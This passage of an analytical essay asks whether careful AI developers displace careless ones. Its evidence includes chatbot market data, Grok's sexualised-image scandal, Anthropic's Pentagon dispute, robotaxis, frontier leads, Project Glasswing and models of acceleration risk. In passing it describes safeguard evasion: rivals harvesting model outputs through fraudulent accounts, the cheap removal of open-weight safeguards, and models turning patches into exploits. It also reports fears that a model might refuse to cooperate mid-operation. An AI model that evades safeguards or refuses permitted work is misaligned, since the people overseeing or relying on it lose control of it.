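Consumers moved more visibly. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* cites Apptopia figures showing that Claude's share of daily chatbot app users rose from 1.4 percent in January 2026 to 14.9 percent in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8 to 30.7 percent. Between January and March, monthly American downloads rose by 6.75 million for Claude and by 6.46 million for all the apps together, so the other apps' combined downloads fell slightly.

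Apptopia's July brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), comes closest to measuring a diversion ratio. It followed people for 30 days before and after they downloaded a second chatbot. It covered four groups: ChatGPT users who tried Claude, Claude users who tried ChatGPT, and users of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, who tried either. The ChatGPT users who tried Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT afterward. The other three groups, including both groups of Grok users, spent more time in their old app.

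The ChatGPT users averaged 24.9 minutes a day in ChatGPT and 26.1 in Claude. They gave up three to four minutes of ChatGPT for 26 minutes of Claude, depending on whether the 24.9 figure is from before or after the download. That implies a diversion ratio of only 0.13 to 0.15, which is low enough for total harm to rise in the illustration above. The estimate is crude because minutes are a poor measure of harm and people may open the two apps on different numbers of days.

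The result for Grok is also less favorable than it appears. Apptopia measured time per daily active user, so a person who stopped opening Grok dropped out of the average instead of lowering it. Those who remained were the keenest users. In the same brief, Apptopia found that casual users were leaving and that Grok's daily American users had fallen by 28.2 percent since April. Some of those who left presumably went to Claude or ChatGPT, but the brief gives no number.

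The September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Americans' daily use of chatbot apps, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, was 13.9 percent lower in August than at its May peak. Claude's daily users fell 7 percent in August. Copilot lost 84 percent of its daily American users between March and July, before Microsoft merged the app with its business version. So a weak product can lose most of its users quickly in this market, but there is little sign that consumers were choosing chatbots based on safety.

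### Grok's image scandal

In late December 2025 people on X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*).

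Grok is one of the clearest cases of carelessness. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU.

Grok gained American market share during the backlash over its sexualized images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) put its share at 17.8 percent in January, up from 14 percent in December. Reuters' figures seem to cover only the three largest chatbots, since they add up to 100 percent, but Blacker's wider count also rose, from 12 to a record 15.2 percent. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, observed that downloads surged just as the story broke. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main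 reason for Grok's growth. Whatever the causes, the availability of better-behaved chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not stop Grok from gaining share.

X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, Social Media Today reported. Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* attributes the earlier growth largely to the image feature and says bans and restrictions abroad forced xAI to limit it.

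The timing fits, but the restrictions may not explain the whole fall in downloads. Claude was growing very fast in the same months, and downloads often fall after a burst of publicity. Reuters also found in February that the separate Grok chatbot would still make such images when asked, so people who wanted them had not entirely lost the feature.

Regulators acted mainly through pressure, since their formal cases moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and had not reached a decision by October. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that by then SpaceXAI had stopped British users from making or viewing pornographic content with the standalone chatbot. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, while the European Commission's case against X over Grok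 was still open.

Grok regained some users by improving. Apptopia found that after Grok 4.6 came out in August, the app's American downloads rose 16.6 percent in a month and its daily users rose 1.9 percent, the first increase since February.

Some people who wanted such images could also get them elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which examines requests on the anonymous forum 4chan, describes commercial websites that need only an uploaded photograph and a click. Other people train small add-ons on pictures of one person and combine them with a published image model. A more capable Claude or ChatGPT takes no business from these services as long as Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to make the pictures.

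### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic lost business in its dispute with the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) because of the limits it set, even though it had been well placed to keep the work. According to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company said in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to win defence contracts worth up to $200 million each.

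The department then sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026): mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

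Other developers took Anthropic's place. By 1 May, Harris and Cho write, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). As of September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

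This had little to do with Claude's capability. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks collapsed, which suggests that it valued the product. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television in November that the problem was Anthropic's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

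In August a district judge found one of the designations unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a separate law. The appeals court's ruling makes it harder to argue that care attracts customers, because the government, as a customer, treated a safeguard as a reliability problem. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

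In terms of the formula, the work moved in the wrong direction. It left a firm that limited the use of its models and went to firms the department found more accommodating. If the replacements cause more harm per unit, total harm rises by that difference for every unit that moved. I would be cautious about assuming they do, because accepting a government's terms is different from testing a model badly, and Google's models may be as reliable as Anthropic's for most of the same tasks.

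Anthropic also gained customers during the dispute. Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude, and its American downloads rose from under 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March. Some people may have chosen Claude because Anthropic had refused the department, but new products and free publicity would also have attracted users. Civilian government use grew too. Anthropic says weekly users of its government version increased about eightfold after February, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. This growth did not replace any military use of other companies' models.

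### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are the clearest case of careless developers leaving a market while a more careful one grew. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber resumed testing elsewhere on a small scale, then gave its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, in a deal announced in December 2020.

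Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got further. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and an increasingly competitive market.

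Waymo went from about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. Competition from its more capable service may have helped push General Motors to give up on Cruise. But by then Cruise's cars were already off the road because of an accident and a regulator's action, and Uber had pulled back years before Waymo was a large business.

Most of Waymo's growth did not come from Cruise either, which had stopped carrying passengers before Waymo became large. Without Waymo, its riders would mostly have taken a car with a human driver or not travelled. The effect of its growth on harm therefore depends on how safe its cars are compared with human drivers, and Waymo's own studies report far fewer injury crashes per mile. If those studies are right, a careful developer can do a great deal of good by replacing something other than a careless developer. Uber has returned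 to the business as an adopter, offering Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

Cruise's rush is what economic theory would predict. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can make firms deploy AI too early when being first brings an advantage. They also find that firms may wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments for free. Waymo was older than Cruise and probably ahead of it technically, so we can't tell how much of its success came from patience and how much from a better product.

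Robotaxis differ from chatbots in that crashes happen in public, investigators can usually tell whose car was involved, and a company needs a permit to operate. California took Cruise off the road in about three weeks, whereas Ofcom had not decided its Grok case after nine months. A careless firm can keep its customers for much longer when harm is harder to trace and nobody can withdraw its licence.

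### What better models do to careless adopters

The hope is that companies will replace bad systems with better models, but a company that trusts the new model more may also give it more tasks. If the new model has half the error rate and the company uses it for three times as many tasks, the number of AI errors rises by half. That is still an improvement if people had been doing the extra tasks and making more mistakes than the new model.

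The available figures show that businesses using AI are applying it to more kinds of work. Kharazian found that customer service and support teams accounted for 0.8 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June 2026, and 13.3 percent in October. He thinks they may be putting models into chatbots that deal with customers. In a chatbot, a mistake that an engineer might have caught can reach a customer directly. He also considers this work a good candidate for cheaper, faster models rather than the most capable ones, which is a problem for a careful firm that competes by having the best model.

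Falling prices have a similar effect. The amount of text that companies process with AI is growing faster than their spending on it. The median firm that uses Ramp's proxy for open-weight models spends about 23 times as much per employee on AI as the median business that buys any AI. Ramp suggests that cheap models let these firms do more with AI. Neither finding measures harm, and much of the additional work may be safe.

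Better tools have increased harmful use for faked sexual images. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, earlier face-swapping software took considerable technical skill, and the newer services take almost none. The people using these services want the harmful result, and improvements in the underlying models help them get it. Unlike careless organisations, they would not switch to a safer product that worked better.

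There is much less evidence that adopters retire bad systems when a better model appears. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that many of the crime and insurance predictors that worry critics still run on decades-old statistics, so years of progress at the frontier have not removed them. Partial improvement can also make people less careful. The car in Tempe had driven itself well enough, for long enough, that its safety driver was watching something other than the road.

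## How long does a lead last, and what can it buy?

A careful firm that takes few customers from careless ones may still gain a period when nobody else has the same capability. How long that period lasts depends on the rival. In 2026 the leading American developers were a few weeks apart, while the best open-weight and Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind them.

### Measuring a lead in months

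The research organisation Epoch AI measures lags with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for the day, and the average was four months.

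For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap in scores of 8 points is equivalent to about seven months.

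A lead that looks small as a percentage can take months to close. Eight points on Epoch AI's index is only about 5 percent of the leading score, but open-weight developers take around half a year to make it up. The 2.7 percent gap that Stanford's AI Index found between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), may therefore be more significant than it looks.

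Two government institutes have made their own measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the hacking skills of leading open-weight models with those of frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. Epoch AI also has a separate index for hacking and reports the results in *Open-weight models*.

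| Comparison | Source and period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | UK AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese behind American, general ability | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
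| DeepSeek V4 behind American models | CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months |

The true lags are probably longer than the lower figures. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare their models for. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so public indexes can't include them.

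The trend is less clear. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had since shrunk. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind as American restrictions on chips and copying take effect.

The leading developers are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days. Google was ahead again on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed it two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so it is fairer to call the two companies level. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still has the longest stay at the top, as Epoch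 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July.

### How followers catch up

Followers can copy published methods, and even a secret method loses much of its value once rivals know it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, and some used several times less computing power for training.

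Researchers who change employers take methods with them. This helps leaders as well as followers, since the richest companies can pay the most and often hire from smaller rivals. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas alone could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

Training on a rival's outputs helps followers more. In this practice, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it admits is patchy, that this can cut the computing power needed for a given ability several-fold. It takes only about 4 billion tokens of text to transfer many of the abilities of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models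 can acquire only part of a stronger model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Leading developers can refuse to serve rivals, but rivals can get around this by hiding who they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. A rival that uses these outputs for distillation still has to train its own model. Stealing a model's trained parameters would be worse, because the rival would have the leader's model at once and the lead would be gone.

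Falling costs help even followers who copy nothing. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it halves in a little over three months and falls to a tenth in about eleven. Some scores get cheaper much faster. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75 percent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

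These are the costs of running a model, so they show most directly how soon a careless adopter can afford to use a model that was once at the frontier. An organisation with a tenth of the money needed today would have to wait less than a year. If training costs fell equally fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would also be about eleven months behind. The measured lags are shorter, which suggests that developers catch up partly by copying.

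The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests. At the slower rate, a tenfold fall takes nearly two years.

Greater computing power helps a leader stay ahead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. A leader can also withhold its strongest model from the public so that rivals can't train on its outputs. If AI systems come to do much of the research, the developer with the best systems and the most chips to run them may pull further ahead. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small so far but will probably grow within a few years.

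### Pausing while still ahead

One use of a lead is to pause for safety, and Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead so that there would be time for a six-month pause. The measured lead over China is seven or eight months, so if all American developers stopped for six months, they would be barely ahead when they restarted. A single company has only a few weeks before its American rivals pass it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted two weeks or less, which is about as long as a lead of a few weeks allows.

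Amodei has proposed a rule that would share the delay among developers, under which any developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That is around half of the American lead over China, and much more than any American company could give up alone. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait by itself. Lifland expects this would delay the same milestone by about four weeks if the company continued it throughout the period of fastest progress.

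The value of a few months' lead depends on what researchers can do in that time. Karnofsky hoped that early human-level AI systems would do safety research, which would make each month of a pause far more productive. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years even with such help. If he is right, no existing lead is nearly long enough, and a pause would mainly provide time to negotiate with China. A few months could still be enough for a more limited task, such as finding out whether a particular model is safe to use.

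### Giving defenders a head start

A lead can also give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. It withheld the model from the public and, under Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

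The partners found flaws quickly, with more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By the end of July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners.

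Repairs were much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* put the number of patches at more than 9,300 in October, or about one for every 14 or 15 flaws found. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had the most trouble. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. It was still early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before making a flaw public, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15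 more fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

VulnCheck's count seems to cover mainly open-source software, so it misses much of what the partners repaired in their own code. It may also miss fixes that maintainers didn't announce, a problem Anthropic had mentioned in May. Still, the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them in both sets of figures.

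Companies with paid security teams did better. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google had patched all 62 catalogued flaws that a later, unreleased Claude model found in Chrome. Businesses that used an ordinary Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A head start therefore helped organisations that were already well defended the most, and many others depend on open-source software that has fared worse.

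Nobody has measured how many attacks the project prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it traced to Anthropic. That may be because the flaws were fixed in time, or because most were of little use to attackers.

### When others had similar models

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5, both date from April 2026. UK AISI reported that they showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to customers on 23 April, with safeguards that open-weight models lack. The date when a similar model became available without effective safeguards mattered more to defenders.

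How long followers took to catch up depended on the skill. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws in targeted tests. Writing exploits took followers longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched leading American models on some general benchmarks in July, but CAISI (2026) and UK AISI found it far behind at hacking. In 41 tests on the software inside Chrome, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best models did 20 times on average. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, since training on a rival's answers may raise general scores without transferring the hardest skills.

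Zhipu narrowed the gap in August with GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8 for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, but 54.4 percent on a test of writing exploits, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. This account comes from the House committee, which does not name the developer, and American developers have a commercial interest in alarm about Chinese models. But Epoch AI's hacking index shows a similar lag.

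Anthropic's lead over open-weight models therefore lasted about two months for finding flaws and about five for exploiting them. The five-month lead is close to the low end of Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

### Setting standards

The leader meets a new danger first, so it can work out how to handle it before others have to. Anthropic's restricted release may have set an example. Zhipu at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published its own list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Both steps resemble Project Glasswing, though the sources do not say whether Zhipu was copying it. The restriction was short-lived,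 and by November the House committee was describing the model's weights as publicly available.

Anthropic has since turned Glasswing into a permanent system with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried 10 hacking challenges five times each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For approved defenders, they blocked 46. For approved teams that simulate attacks, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times. This standard is workable for a company that runs its model on its own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot apply it because users can remove the safeguards. According to the House committee, removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

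Government standards can also leave out some models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks covers some closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A leader has only a few months to help write rules that will also cover the developers trailing it.

### When delay is enough

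People who doubt the value of a lead say it delays careless deployment but does not prevent it. Project Glasswing supports the point about prevention, since a comparable open-weight model appeared within about five months. Whether a lead causes any delay is less certain. A careless model that arrives five months after the careful one may arrive no later than it would have without the lead, and it may arrive sooner if followers learn from the leader.

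Suppose that a careless model would cause harm *h* in every month that it is in use, over a period of *H* months. If its arrival is delayed by *d* months, and defenders use their head start to cut the monthly harm by a fraction *f*, the total is

*h*(1 − *f*)(*H* − *d*).

If *h* = 10 and *H* = 60, total harm is 600 when nobody does anything. A six-month delay with no repairs lowers it to 540. Repairs that cut monthly harm by 30 percent lower it to 420 with no delay. If the leader's speed makes the careless model arrive three months earlier, total harm rises to 630 without repairs but is still only 441 with them. In this example, the repairs need to cut monthly harm by only about 5 percent to offset the earlier arrival.

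Delay is therefore most useful when defenders can make lasting repairs before it ends. Fixing software flaws comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average, and finders usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to update. A well-staffed company can complete these steps within five months. A leader that stays ahead can also find and fix more flaws with each new model, although it then has to keep racing.

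The last stage, when users install the update, is the hardest to speed up. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have such a model, they can use every published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, an AI company, used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during a breach.

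A lead at the frontier gives no protection against models that are already public, and some attackers need nothing newer. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Other dangers can't be fixed with a patch. A few months' warning does not make a careless hospital test its software properly or stop people from wanting faked sexual images. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe takes many years, a few months would not be enough for that either. In these cases a lead helps only if governments or companies use the time to change what the careless developer is able or allowed to do.

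## Does faster progress itself raise the risk?

A careful firm can use a lead to do safety work, but speeding up AI progress to gain that lead leaves everyone less time for such work before dangerous capabilities arrive. Researchers need months to run experiments and understand the results, and governments need years to write rules and train inspectors. If a dangerous capability arrives in 2028 instead of 2030, they have two fewer years to do this work, even if the firm that sped up its arrival is as careful as it says.

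*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to expand a risky technology gradually. People can learn how harmful it is before it is widely used, and they have time to reduce the harm through laws, institutions or technical work such as AI safety research. The paper also considers the possibility that harm is harder to reduce once the technology is in wide use.

The essay *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* compares each advance in AI to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted against us as models improve. It also argues that small gains compound, so slight progress today could bring a catastrophe much closer. Critics in the comments replied that this conclusion doesn't follow from exponential growth, the essay's own model. If capability doubles every year, a trick that adds 10 percent is worth about seven weeks of normal progress, so every later milestone arrives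 only about seven weeks sooner.

The answer changes if AI speeds up AI research, because growth can then be faster than exponential. In a simple model, the rate of progress rises with the square of capability, and the time left before capability becomes infinite is inversely proportional to its current level. A 10 percent gain then removes one eleventh of the remaining time, which is about eleven months if ten years remain and about one month if one year remains. No real technology grows without limit, but under such growth a small early gain could shorten the remaining time by far more than seven weeks.

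AI companies already expect their models to take over much of their research. A 2026 statement from company employees and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Clark reproduces in full, says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. It warns that AI capabilities could then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. By the end, research is ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power.

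AI can also speed up safety research. If it makes capabilities research and safety research both ten times as fast, developers reach each new level of capability with as much safety knowledge as they would have had without the speedup. If capabilities research goes ten times as fast and safety research only three times, they reach each level after 30 percent as much new safety work. I think safety work will probably speed up less, since part of it consists of watching how people use a model over months, and better programming tools won't make legislatures meet more often.

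### State risk and transition risk

Whether speed raises the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. State risk accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, every extra year with nuclear weapons adds to the chance of nuclear war. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from moving to a new level, as when a developer trains a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down prolongs state risk, and it reduces transition risk only if people use the time to learn how to make the next step safer. During a complete pause there is no transition risk, but existing models can still do harm.

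Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world must get through a dangerous period before it has AI good enough to end the danger. At normal speed the period lasts ten years, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the final step to that AI carries a 10 percent risk. Doubling the speed shortens the period to five years. The effect on the risk of the final step depends on how much the five lost years of safety work would have achieved.

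| Case | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Double speed, safety work has no effect | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Double speed, each year of safety work removes half a point | 5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Double speed, each year of safety work removes 2 points | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The totals add the two risks together, which slightly overstates the combined risk. Each year skipped by moving faster avoids one point of state risk. Extra speed therefore lowers the total if a year of safety work would have removed less than one point of risk, and raises it if that work would have removed more.

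In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applied the same rule to superintelligence. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those numbers, hurrying makes sense only if another year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add roughly 0.0001 percent a year, one ten-thousandth of that threshold. Human-made dangers, such as engineered diseases, are larger, but a risk of 1 percent a year would add up to 63 percent over a century.

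If displacement works, it mostly reduces state risk. Unreliable hospital software and systems that fake sexual images do harm for as long as people use them, so replacing them sooner would help. But a careful firm that tries to do this by pushing the frontier has to train a model more capable than any before it. That is a transition, and the earlier the firm trains the model, the less it knows about it. McAleese's superintelligence would at least end most other dangers if it went well, whereas a slightly better chatbot from a careful company would leave the careless developers in business and the dangerous period would continue.

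### Growth as a way to safety

The most developed argument that speed makes the world safer comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. (This is the same Aschenbrenner who wanted the United States to have a two-year lead.) Write *A* for the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) for the hazard rate at that level, and *v*(*A*) for the speed at which the world passes through it. Cumulative risk is then

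*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*). The world passes through every level in any case, so doubling the speed halves the time it spends at each and halves the risk. Standing still is the worst choice in this model. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

This helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and the paper gives an economic reason to expect this. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's suggestion in the 1950s that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth makes the richer, safer period arrive sooner.

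In the paper's own example, the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If safety work in each of those ten years would otherwise have raised it by even 0.1 points, the jump would make survival less likely. A jump in all technology would presumably bring some safety tools with it, so this comparison slightly understates the benefit of speed.

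The main limit of this result is its assumption that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, while policies and protective tools improve on a fixed timetable and multiply the hazard rate by (1 + *t*)^(−2). Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is less than 1. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 increases cumulative risk from 2 to 5 and lowers the chance of survival from about 14 percent to under 1 percent. If *k* is 1 or more, the chance of survival is zero.

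A careful AI company that accelerates is much closer to this example than to balanced growth. It speeds up AI, and perhaps some safety research that uses AI, but not treaties or the training of inspectors.

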